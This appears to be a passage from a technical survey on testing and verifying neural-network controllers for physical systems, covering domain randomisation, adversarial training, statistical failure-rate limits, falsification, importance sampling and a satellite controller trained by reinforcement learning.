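A perception system may be accurate in some places and poor in others, so a single limit on its error is often looser than necessary where the system is accurate. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the state space into regions and gives each its own limit. The limits come from *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to bound the next one. For example, given 99 past errors, there is at least a 95% probability that the next one is no larger than the 95th smallest. This guarantee requires the new error to come from the same conditions as the past ones. The paper applies the method to a simulated car on a hill and to a small racing car with a laser scanner.

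*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) goes further and includes the images in the proof. Its method replaces the camera with a *surrogate*, a network that generates the image for a given state and conditions such as lighting. The proof then covers every image the surrogate can generate. The paper applies the method to a car whose controller, trained by reinforcement learning, must brake before an obstacle. It divides the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

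| Surrogate | Proved safe | Found a failure | Undecided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 GPU-hours |
| Greyscale, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| Colour, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

A cell with a failure contains at least one starting state from which the simulated car fails, but other starting states in it may be safe. Most of the undecided colour cells had not yet been analysed. The plant has only two state variables, so nearly all the effort goes into the images and the network that processes them.

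The guarantee holds only for the surrogate. Akinwande and colleagues compared the surrogate's images with held-out frames from a driving simulator, but there is no proof that the guarantee extends to a real camera. They also had to trade the perception network's accuracy against the number of cells they could verify. The most accurate of the three networks they tried misjudged distances by 0.17 metres on average, and they verified 10 cells with it in about ten GPU-hours. With a simpler network that was off by 0.38 metres, they verified 120.

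## Wrong model parameters, and training on varied ones

A wrong constant in the model doesn't affect the measurements, but it means the plant responds to a command differently than the model predicts. *Parametric uncertainty* means that the model's equations have the right form and only their constants are wrong. *Unmodelled dynamics* are effects that no choice of constants can reproduce, because the equations have no term for them. For example, under u = −2x, the state of the plant dx/dt = ax + gu can only grow or shrink, whatever a and g are. If the real motor responds with a lag of one second, x oscillates forever, and training on varied values of a and g would never produce that oscillation.

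The same error can be a wrong parameter or an unmodelled effect, depending on the simulator. Kunapuli and colleagues trained a quadrotor network with ideal motors, so motor lag was unmodelled, and the network later did badly with realistic motors. If a simulator includes motor lag, the length of the lag is a parameter that training can vary.

### A motor that is too weak

Let the clipped network's command act with a factor g, so that the plant is

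dx/dt = x + g·u, with u = −clip(2x, −1, 1)

When x is close to zero, the gain margin found earlier applies, so the loop is stable for any g above 0.5. Further out, the push towards zero is at most g, so x recovers only if it starts between −g and g.

| Factor g | Further loss of gain tolerated near zero | Delay margin near zero | Starts that recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 s | −1 to 1 |
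| 0.75 | 33% | 0.75 s | −0.75 to 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 17% | 0.88 s | −0.6 to 0.6 |

If the motor loses a quarter of its strength, the recoverable range also shrinks by a quarter. The local margins still look ample, and the delay margin even improves. A test can miss the problem, depending on where it starts. With the motor strength g drawn uniformly between 0.75 and 1.25, every run from x = 0.7 succeeds, but one run in ten from x = 0.8 fails.

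### Training on the average plant

The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, which *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) traces to Tobin and colleagues. The engineer chooses a range for each uncertain constant. Before each episode, the program draws a value from every range and holds it until the episode ends. The policy does not receive these values, and the learning algorithm updates it as usual. As *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the objective is the average return over the whole family of plants:

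maximise over π the average of J(π, P) for P drawn from the ranges

Robust control instead maximises the smallest J(π, P). To see how the two differ, suppose the controller u = −kx must bring the plant dx/dt = ax + u from x = 1 to zero, and the cost is the integral of u² over time. When k > a, this cost is k²/(2(k − a)). Suppose also that a has a nominal value of 1 but can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5.

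| What the design minimises | Gain k | Cost at a = 1 | Average cost | Cost at a = 1.5 | Delay margin at a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal cost | 2 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 4.00 | 0.60 s |
| Average cost | 2.27 | 2.03 | 2.14 | 3.35 | 0.55 s |
| Worst cost | 3 | 2.25 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 0.44 s |

Designing for the average makes performance on the nominal plant about 1% worse, and designing for the worst case makes it about 12% worse. Both also raise the gain, which reduces the delay margin. So training on a range of constants can make a controller less tolerant of an error that the training leaves out, such as delay.

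All three gains stabilise every plant in the range. Minimising the average cost guarantees this, because any k below 1.5 would let some plants diverge at infinite cost. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the average is infinite whenever a controller fails to stabilise a non-negligible share of the plants.

Reinforcement learning usually lacks this protection, because episodes are finite and a failed one loses only a limited amount of reward. A policy that earns 100 on 98% of plants and nothing on the rest averages 98, so it would score higher than a policy that earns 95 on every plant.

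Training also covers only the plants that the program samples. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, prove that their method can always take a training step that keeps every sampled plant stable, but the proof applies to linear controllers and does not extend to the plants between the samples. Other theoretical work bounds how much performance a policy trained on varied plants loses on the real system. But according to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known bounds require a finite set of commands, whereas a motor voltage can take any value in a range.

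### Training against an opponent

*Adversarial training* replaces the random draws with a second network, the opponent, which changes the plant to make the controller perform as badly as possible. The opponent's reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. Training alternates between improving the controller with the opponent held fixed and improving the opponent with the controller held fixed.

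The aim is to maximise the worst-case score, but the opponent may not find the worst case. The score under its best attack is only an upper limit on the controller's true worst-case score, so this method does not provide a certificate either.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* compares the two kinds of training on a simulated 4.9-kilogram aircraft that flies figure-eight paths in wind. The opponent adds an offset to each of six aerodynamic coefficients, which determine the forces and turning moments on the aircraft. The limits on the offsets' size and rate of change came from flight data. Other policies trained with random offsets within the same limits. Each row of the table is an average over four policies, each tested on 1,000 flights.

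| Offsets in training | Training rounds | Average path error | Largest error in a flight, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Opponent | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Opponent | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

Adversarial training produced the best policies, but when stopped early it also produced the worst, probably because those had not yet converged. After 500 rounds, all four adversarially trained policies had smaller maximum errors than any of the eight trained on random offsets. Each adversarial round takes about twice as much simulation, since the opponent needs its own flights. The extra simulation is unlikely to explain the result, because the policies trained on random offsets tracked no better after 500 rounds than after 100.

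The opponent in these tests had trained against a conventional controller, so it had not searched for the weaknesses of any learned policy. An opponent trained against the best policies might do more damage.

The offsets also differ from ordinary parameter errors, which stay constant for the whole flight. Their rate limits let each coefficient swing from one extreme to the other within 0.16 seconds. An offset also adds a force instead of changing how strongly the aircraft responds to, say, its elevator. Because the opponent receives the tracking error, it can partly imitate a wrong response by making the offset follow the aircraft's motion, which random offsets cannot do.

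The study then trained a policy for 1,000 rounds and compared it with a conventional controller. The policy's average path error was about half the conventional controller's. The policy's largest error averaged 6.50 metres under random offsets and 8.02 metres under the opponent, compared with 9.90 and 12.12 metres for the conventional controller.

That controller switches between linear designs for 25 flight conditions. Its design method allows for an uncertain state at each switch but not for aerodynamic error. The study therefore compares a policy trained for the tested errors with a controller that was not designed for them. It also warns that its results reflect specific formulations and tuning and should not be generalised.

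### A spacecraft with varied mass, inertia and flaps

Fabisch and colleagues used domain randomisation for a spacecraft that steers with two flaps and a set of thrusters as it descends from 93 to 10 kilometres. They varied:

- the mass, by up to 20% from 1,640 kilograms
- the three principal moments of inertia, by up to 10% each
- the direction of the inertia axes, by up to 10°
- the bandwidth of the flap actuators, which measures how fast they respond, from 12 to 30 radians per second (the nominal value is 30)
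- the starting angles, by up to 5° each

The conventional controller was a PID law with gains designed at 21 points along the nominal flight. Fabisch and colleagues compared it with a network that controlled the vehicle alone and with a *hybrid*, which added the network's output to the conventional command. They trained each learned controller three times and tested all the controllers on 100 combinations of constants. In the table, "large error" means the error that the controller exceeded 2% of the time, and "large flap change" means the change it exceeded 10% of the time.

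| Controller | Flights completed | Median error, angle of attack | Large error, angle of attack | Large flap change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 79% | 0.05° | 2.96° | 0.01° |
| Hybrid | 93–94% | 0.05–0.07° | 0.59–0.83° | 0.10–0.26° |
| Network alone | 98–100% | 0.10–0.12° | 0.80–0.86° | 0.39–0.48° |

The conventional controller failed most often with slow flaps and strongly rotated inertia axes. It became unstable when the flap bandwidth was below 14 radians per second. If the bandwidths were drawn evenly from 12 to 30, about 11 of the 100 combinations would be below 14, which could account for about half of the controller's 21 failures.

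The hybrid still contains the conventional controller, which seems to limit its success rate. However, it tracks almost as precisely as that controller in ordinary conditions and avoids most of the large errors. Both learned designs move the flaps much more than the conventional controller does. The flaps can move at most 1.07° in one step, and the network alone often used over a third of that.

Fabisch and colleagues also tried choosing the training plants deliberately instead of at random, but this gave no clear benefit. One method, which trained on the hardest plants first, produced three policies that completed none of the 100 flights.

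### The price in nominal performance

A wider range of model parameters makes learning harder and may make the policy cautious everywhere. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), the error in a humanoid robot's forward speed was 0.20 metres per second after training on the chosen ranges, 0.27 on wider ranges and 0.35 on narrower ones.

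In *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies With L1 Adaptive Control*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained policies to swing up and balance a two-link arm with a motor at only one joint. Training over moderate ranges of mass and motor gain produced a good policy. Wider ranges produced worse policies, even when the motor could use more torque.

Other comparisons found little or no loss of performance on the nominal model. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) reports that training on a narrow range often improved results even in tests centred on the nominal model, although wider ranges could undo the gain. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), the policy trained without randomisation was slightly slower in simulation than the randomised one, even though the simulated trail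 had no noise or varied constants. On the real robot, policies trained without randomisation vibrated strongly and fell at once.

Training reward can also be a misleading measure of robustness. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a quadrotor that balances a pendulum, with its mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10%. The policy trained with this variation received less reward during training than the nominal policy, 398 against 428, because it trained on harder plants. On 1,000 test episodes with varied constants, it averaged 643, compared with 440 for the nominal policy.

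Better measurements can reduce the performance lost by training on varied parameters, because they narrow the ranges that training must cover. Fujinami and colleagues analysed this for linear plants whose constants are estimated from experiments. They drew the training plants from the range of values consistent with the data, which shrinks as data accumulate. With enough data, the performance gap between the averaged design and the optimal controller shrinks at the best possible rate, as it does for a design that treats the estimates as exact. Their bound on this gap is larger for a worst-case design, but that design can stabilise the plant with less accurate estimates, so it may be the better choice when data are scarce.

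### Policies that infer the constants

A fixed gain is a compromise between plants. In the example with costs, the best gain for a known a is 2a, which gives a cost of 2a. A controller that set its gain to 2a for each plant would therefore have a worst cost of 3.00, equal to the lowest in the table, and an average cost of 2.00, compared with 2.14 for the best fixed gain. It could calculate a from x, u and dx/dt, since dx/dt = ax + u. A policy that receives recent states and commands can in principle learn to do the same.

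In some cases memory is essential. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give this example:

next x = a·x + u, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1

With u = kx, the loop is stable only if a + k lies between −1 and 1, and no k achieves this for both plants. But the rule u = −0.21·(previous x) stabilises both. Without a command, the current x is a times the previous one, so their signs match if a is positive and differ if a is negative. The rule uses this information without computing a.

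A controller may need a longer history when the plants are more varied. For ten simulated pendulums with masses and lengths drawn between 0.5 and 5, training succeeded only when the linear controller could use at least the five latest states. No algorithm can determine in general how much history a linear controller needs for three or more plants.

There are also sets of plants that no linear controller can handle, however long its memory. In one such set, the next x is x + b·u, where b is either 1.1 or −1.1, so the direction in which the motor pushes is not known in advance. A nonlinear policy could send a trial command, measure which way x moves, and choose the sign of later commands to match.

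### Correcting a fixed policy

An engineer can also leave the policy unchanged and add a correction to its commands, as Cheng and colleagues do with *L1 adaptive control*. A predictor runs the nominal model alongside the real plant, and the method treats any difference between them as the effect of an unknown disturbance. A filter removes the fastest changes from the estimated disturbance, and the correction cancels what remains.

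Suppose that g is 0.75 and x is 0.3. The network commands −0.6, and the nominal model predicts that x will change at a rate of −0.3. With the weak motor, the rate is only −0.15. The correction strengthens the command until it reaches −0.8, when the motor delivers the intended −0.6.

For the clipped network, this restores nearly the whole recoverable range from −1 to 1, provided the motor accepts commands up to 1.33. If the motor cannot go beyond 1, the range remains −0.75 to 0.75.

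In simulation, Cheng and colleagues reduced the motor gain of the two-link arm to 30% of its nominal value. The randomised policy then performed much worse, but with the correction its performance fell only slightly. A policy trained without randomisation did about as well once it had the correction. On the real arm, the randomised policy failed only in the scenario with the largest changes in gain and mass, and with the correction it succeeded there too. But in one hardware test, Cheng and colleagues had to slow the filter to prevent large vibrations, because the randomised policy had a relatively high gain. The one-line example suggests the same weakness, since designing for varied plants raised the gain and reduced the delay margin.

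The method works well only for *matched* errors, which act on the plant in the same place as the command. A weak motor causes such an error, but wind that pushes a quadrotor sideways does not, because the propellers cannot push sideways unless the craft tilts first. In simulation, the correction brought the quadrotor close to its ideal path despite damaged propellers or up to five times the nominal mass and inertia, but it only partly compensated for wind. The method also requires a nominal model in which the command enters linearly. It assumes noise-free measurements, though moderate noise caused no serious trouble on the real arm.

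### Testing on the training range

If engineers test a policy on the ranges they trained it on, a high score may show only that the training worked. This objection applies to much of the re-entry result. Fabisch and colleagues found that policies trained on the nominal model were sensitive to changes in inertia and starting angles. They overcame this by varying both in training, but then tested the new policies on values drawn from the training ranges.

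A limited range is acceptable in itself, since a linear proof also covers only a stated set of plants. If the real spacecraft's mass and inertia lie within the ranges, the controller only needs to work there. The objection is more serious for the comparison with the conventional controller, whose gains were tuned for the nominal flight. Tuning those gains on the same varied plants would show how much of the advantage comes from the network and how much from the training conditions.

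The slow flaps are a partial exception. Fabisch and colleagues found that very slow flaps made training too difficult, so they trained with bandwidths of 25 to 30 but still tested from 12 to 30. They describe this change when comparing training schedules. If it also applied to the final policies, as seems likely, nearly three quarters of the tested bandwidth range was absent from their training. Policies trained only at the nominal bandwidth also handled slow flaps better than the conventional controller did, so training on slow flaps cannot fully explain the network's success with them.

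*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends testing on parameter settings kept out of training. Such tests have given mixed results. Cortez and colleagues' agent, retrained with small parameter errors, tracked better than the nominal agent in most tests, even though most of the tested errors were larger than any it had trained on. Cheng and colleagues' policy, trained with randomised parameters, coped with half the motor gain, except when the link masses were well outside their training ranges.

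Testing a policy on new parameter values within the training ranges may be too easy. Marquis and Farhood trained aircraft policies with control surfaces stuck at constant angles and gave the policies the current angle as an input. An ordinary network's largest path error was 37 metres with the rudder stuck, including at angles between those used in training. When the faulty rudder jumped between angles every 0.2 to 1 seconds, the error reached 160 metres, although the network still received the correct angle at every step.

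Marquis and Farhood also tested policies in which a second network takes the fault as input and adjusts the main network. For the two best versions, the largest error rose only from about 22 metres to between 27 and 30. Another version, with a different setting for the size of the adjustment, strayed by more than 150 metres.

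## What a set of passed tests establishes

A record of passed tests puts an upper limit on how often a controller fails, but the limit falls slowly as the tests add up. Suppose an engineer draws the conditions for each run independently at random, and the controller fails in a fraction p of all such runs. The chance that n runs in a row succeed is

(1 − p)^n

The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Setting this chance to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n clean runs, the engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. (The 95% describes the method: a controller that fails more often than the limit produces a clean record at most one time in twenty.)

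| Failure probability to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

The five tests in the first section's example missed the spike. Even if they had been chosen at random, five passes would have ruled out only failure rates above 45%.

The limit holds for any controller and any number of uncertain parameters, which makes it useful for neural networks. But it applies only to the distribution the engineer sampled. In the earlier test of the clipped network with varying motor strength, a million runs from x = 0.7 without a failure would put the failure probability from that start below three in a million, even though one in ten runs from x = 0.8 fails.

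Changing the controller resets the count of passed tests. If run 900 fails and the engineers retrain the network, the 899 earlier successes don't count toward the retrained network, because a different network produced them.

### A thousand simulated recoveries

In *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, Sayyed and Sinha (2026) trained a network to bring a simulated F-18 out of a spin. They combined it with a *sliding-mode controller*, a conventional robust control law that pushes the aircraft back whenever it strays from a chosen path to the target. They ran 1,000 simulations of the combined controller, each with a random starting airspeed, angle of attack, sideslip and three rotation rates, but always with a target angle of attack of 20°.

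Sayyed and Sinha don't say how many runs failed, but they report that the final errors in angle of attack were concentrated within half a degree, well inside the 2° tolerance. If all 1,000 runs succeeded, the failure probability is below 0.3% for starts drawn in the same way. The runs did not vary the aircraft's mass, its aerodynamic coefficients or the wind, although training had varied all three. Sayyed and Sinha therefore call the result an "empirical robustness check" over the tested starting conditions, not an analysis of model uncertainty.

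Even for starting conditions, a failure rate within the 0.3% limit could include failures that matter in practice. Suppose the controller failed only when all six starting values were in the top fifth of their ranges. That happens in one draw out of 15,625, so 1,000 runs would miss it 94% of the time. An actual spin could well begin with such values, because spins combine a high angle of attack with fast rotation.

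The runs also provide little evidence about how the network performs on its own. In the spin-recovery experiments, the sliding-mode law switches on whenever one of the three controlled angles is more than about 3° off target. If the 1,000 runs used the same setting, the law was active for much of each recovery.

### Failure rates too small to measure

Some systems must fail so rarely that no practical amount of testing can confirm it. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, so with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Distinguishing this software from software ten times as likely to fail would take about three failures, or 342 years.

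They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if they fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the assumption of independence would look sound. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence predicts. Networks trained on the same simulator could also fail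 on the same inputs.

Computers have become much faster since 1993. The simulator that Kunapuli and colleagues used for their quadrotors advances about 175,000 control steps per second on one graphics processor, or roughly an hour of flight every second. At that speed, three billion hours without a failure would take about a century on one processor and five weeks on a thousand. Butler and Finelli's arithmetic therefore no longer rules out such a test in simulation, but the resulting failure rate would apply only to the simulator. If the real aircraft has a fault that occurs once in a million hours and the simulator leaves it out, every simulated hour could still pass without a failure.

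Experts on software reliability have long been cautious about such figures. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, also recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

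### Errors in combination

The clipped network, like the linear loop earlier, can fail under two errors that it tolerates separately. Suppose x starts at 0.6 and the motor receives no command until the first measurement has gone round the loop. During a delay of 0.3 seconds, x grows to 0.6 · e^0.3 = 0.81. A motor of strength g can pull x back only from below g, so after this delay the controller fails if g is less than 0.81.

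| Motor strength g | Delay | x when the first command acts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | none | 0.60 | recovers |
| 1 | 0.3 s | 0.81 | recovers |
| 0.75 | 0.3 s | 0.81 | lost |

In tests of one error at a time, the loop would recover from every start up to about 0.74, but with both errors it recovers only from starts below 0.56. The weak motor's delay margin, which is 0.75 seconds near zero, again does not reflect this smaller range.

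The number of runs needed to test every combination grows quickly with the number of parameters. With 40 levels each of latency, estimation error and parameter error, testing each separately takes 120 runs and a full grid takes 64,000. With five values for each parameter, a full grid takes 25 runs for two parameters, 15,625 for six and nearly ten million for ten. Testing the ten parameters only in pairs takes 1,125 runs. This would catch a failure like the one in the table, but not one that requires three errors at once.

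Testing every combination of errors on a grid is impractical when the errors can change during a run. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) tested a simulated F-16 system that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground. Six measurement errors can change at each of 200 steps, so every run involves 1,200 numbers. Trying every combination of just two values for each number would take more than 10^361 runs.

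### Searching for a failure

An engineer can use an optimiser to search for conditions in which the controller violates a stated requirement, instead of covering all the conditions. A run that violates the requirement is a *counterexample*, and the method is called *counterexample search* or falsification.

The optimiser needs a score that measures how close each run came to failing. In the example above, if the motor strength varies between 0.75 and 1.25 and the delay between 0 and 0.3 seconds, only 1.5% of random draws fail, so a hundred draws miss the problem about one time in five. A suitable score is the motor strength minus the value of x when the first command acts. It is 0.40 without errors, 0.15 with the weak motor, 0.19 with the delay and −0.06 with both. Because the score falls as either error grows, an optimiser that minimises it soon reaches the combination of weak motor and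 long delay that makes the controller fail.

When running the system many times is impractical, the optimiser can search for failures in a substitute model. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes a method that learns a model of the system from experiments, finds an input that makes the model fail, and tries that input on the system itself. The search continues until the system also fails.

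#### Likely failures

A plain search for failures may return one that is extremely unlikely to occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and Saksena, 2018) presents a method that looks for the most likely path to a failure. Like the trained opponents described earlier, the method uses reinforcement learning to choose disturbances that make the controller fail. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), for example, the disturbances are changes to the controller's input images.

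The reward favours probable disturbances. If a run ends without a failure, the algorithm also loses points for the *miss distance*, a measure of how far the run was from failing, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020). To see the effect of favouring probable disturbances, suppose that random pushes follow a bell curve and add up over four steps. Four pushes of one standard deviation each have the same total as a single push of four standard deviations, but are about 400 times as likely. The search therefore tends to find sustained, moderate errors, which were also the harmful ones in the earlier sensor examples.

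Lee and colleagues used the method to search for the most likely mid-air near misses with a prototype system that warns pilots of collisions. A variant of the method searches for conditions in which one system fails and another does not, which would suit comparing a network with the linear controller it is meant to replace.

#### Failures without a useful score

Some tests show only whether the controller failed. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied policies that keep a simulated humanoid standing. The typical policy had trained for 300,000 episodes and fell about once in 110,000 random tests. An engineer would need more than 300,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

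Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict the chance of a fall from each starting pose, using records from training, when the policies were weaker and fell more often. Their search draws many poses, tests the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats. It typically found a fall after 33 tests. This cut the computing time for the search from about three days to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

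The predictor works only if the final policy fails in much the same situations as its weaker predecessors. A simpler search shows how this can go wrong. It retried every pose that had led to a fall in training and was usually faster than random testing, but for one of the five policies it found no falls, because the policy had learned to handle those poses while still falling from others.

#### Found failures and empty searches

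A counterexample proves that the controller violates its requirement somewhere in the searched range, and anyone can check this by repeating the run. It does not prove that the failure is likely, or that the real machine would fail too. The engineer still has to judge whether the disturbances are realistic and whether the simulator is accurate in that situation.

A search that finds no failure proves much less than passing independent random tests. The 3/n limit does not apply, because the optimiser did not draw its runs independently from the operating distribution. A failure may lie behind a region where the score rises, or in a spike too narrow for the optimiser to find. For the pendulum of Junnarkar and colleagues, the area where a search found no violation was slightly larger than the area their proof covered.

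The ARCH-COMP competition also has a category for these tools. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the competition's 2025 problems, which include the F-16 system and two plants with neural controllers. Each tool searches ten times, and the competition reports how many searches find a counterexample and how many simulations the successful ones need. A tool that succeeds seven times out of ten has missed a real failure three times. These results give some idea of how strongly an unsuccessful search suggests that no failure exists, but only for systems similar to those in the competition.

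### Estimating how often rare failures happen

Estimating a failure probability takes more than finding one failure. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability of 10^(−r) to within 10% takes about 10^(r+2) random runs, or about 100 million runs for a one-in-a-million failure.

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs needed by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. If the engineer draws a condition ten times too often, each failure under it counts as a tenth of a failure. In the example with a weak motor and a delay, all the failures occur at motor strengths of 0.75 to 0.81 and delays of 0.22 to 0.30 seconds, a region that covers 3.2% of the full range. If all the runs come from this region, about 47% fail, and multiplying by 3.2% gives the correct overall failure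 rate of 1.5%. An estimate accurate to about 10% then takes roughly 110 runs instead of 6,500.

The reduction in runs depends on knowing where the failures are. If a second group of failures lay outside the box, none of these runs would reach it, and the estimate would be too low however many runs the engineer added.

Delecki and colleagues trained a neural network to learn which disturbances to favour in each state. They tested the method on four systems with conventional controllers and compared it with plain random testing and with the *cross-entropy method*, an older way of learning where to sample. Each estimate used 50,000 runs, and the true value came from ten million random runs. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true probability.

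| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Random testing | Cross-entropy method | Learned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

For the pendulum, 50,000 random runs contain one failure on average, and more than a third of such batches contain none. The cross-entropy method was more misleading. The pendulum can fall left or right, but the method learned to push it in only one direction, so it missed about half the failures. Its estimates of the failure rate were about 54% too low in every trial, so an engineer who judged them by their consistency would have trusted them.

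The learned sampling also showed that the most harmful error for the F-16 system was in the measured roll angle just before the pull-up, because it delayed the manoeuvre.

#### A guaranteed limit from weighted runs

Estimates like these come without a guarantee. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues provide one in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026). They draw a share α of the runs from a region where failures seem likely and the rest from the ordinary distribution. No run can then count for more than 1/(1 − α) ordinary runs, which lets them prove an upper limit on the failure probability at a chosen confidence level. If the suspected region misses some failures, the ordinary draws still cover them, so the limit stays valid but is less tight.

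The method was tested on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables and a conventional controller, using a million runs and allowing a one-in-a-million chance that the upper limit on the failure probability is wrong. The true failure probability was about 1.37%. The method gave a limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary random testing. The improvement is small because failures were not rare here and the suspected failure region missed some of them.

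A related method, *subset simulation*, estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. It might first estimate how often two cars come within ten metres of each other, then how often those runs get within five, and so on down to a collision. If each of six stages has a probability of one in ten, the collision has a probability of one in a million. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, practitioners report that they already use similar techniques but see the large number of variables in a traffic scene as a key limitation.

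### One network or a training method

These limits and estimates describe one set of weights. For a claim about the training method, each complete training run counts as one trial. If ten separately trained networks all meet a requirement, up to 26% of future training runs could still miss it under the formula for clean records. That limit is 63% after three successful runs and 95% after one. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes 59 runs without a failure.

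Sayyed and Sinha trained their controller once, with a fixed random seed, and left repeated trainings to future work. A million more simulations of that controller would give more precise evidence about it but no evidence about the training method. Cortez and colleagues repeated their training nine times, and none of the repeats met all the requirements, which shows how far results for one controller can differ from results for the method. Uesato and colleagues tested five separate agents in each of two tasks. The humanoid agents fell between once in 60,000 episodes and once in 180,000, and the driving agents crashed between once in 200 and once in 2,700.

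The claim about the weights is enough if an engineer installs one fixed network on every aircraft, but an engineer who retrains for each new aircraft needs either the claim about the method or a new set of tests every time.

Random testing can also be too weak to show which network is more reliable. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid policy, saved at different points in training. In the random tests, 36 of them never fell, so the results could not be used to choose among those 36. Importance sampling soon exposed the weaker versions and led to a policy that was more than three times as reliable.

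### Where tests reach further than proofs

A test needs only a system that accepts inputs and produces outputs. The engineer can use the most detailed simulator available, with lookup tables, contact dynamics and the actual flight software, or the machine itself. Dietrich and colleagues note that model-based methods typically rely on simplified models, because the true dynamics are often proprietary or too difficult to model.

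Their second example shows that a simplified model can miss collisions. They started from a set of distances and speeds from which a car should always be able to stop behind another if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. When they simulated a car that brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, about 0.8% of the starting conditions in that set ended in a collision.

Tests can also cover parts of a controller that a proof leaves out. Sayyed and Sinha prove that their combined controller is stable if the sliding-mode term is strong enough to outweigh the network's errors and any disturbance. But the controller switches this term off when the aircraft is close to its target, so the condition cannot hold there. They justify relying on the network alone there by noting that its errors stayed small in simulation. The 1,000 runs tested the whole controller, including the switching, so for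 flight close to the target they are better evidence than the proof.

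## Trials on real hardware, fallback controllers and certification

A trial on the real machine can expose errors that nobody thought to simulate. On 30 October 2025, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning turned a satellite to a commanded direction. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe this in *LeLaR* as the first time an AI-based controller had done so in orbit.

### A satellite turned by a neural network

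The satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kilograms and turns with three reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the satellite's body turns in the other. Once a second, a network with three hidden layers of 64 units outputs a torque for each wheel. Its 39 inputs include two successive readings of the satellite's state and the last command, so its output can depend on how the satellite is responding.

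Djebko and colleagues trained the network entirely in simulation, varying the orbit and changing the moments of inertia by up to 15% on each axis. To get realistic sensor errors, they recorded the sensors of a ground copy of the satellite in a vacuum chamber and cut the record into one-minute pieces. They set the size of the bias from the differences between the pieces' averages and the size of the white noise from the scatter within each piece, then multiplied both by 1.2. The simulator drew the bias once per episode and the noise at every step. The network therefore trained on constant errors, which many of the tests described earlier leave out, as well as on noise.

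The first manoeuvre was a turn of about 150°. The network brought all three axes within 1° of the target in 114 seconds, then held each within about 0.7° for the remaining 276 seconds of the record.

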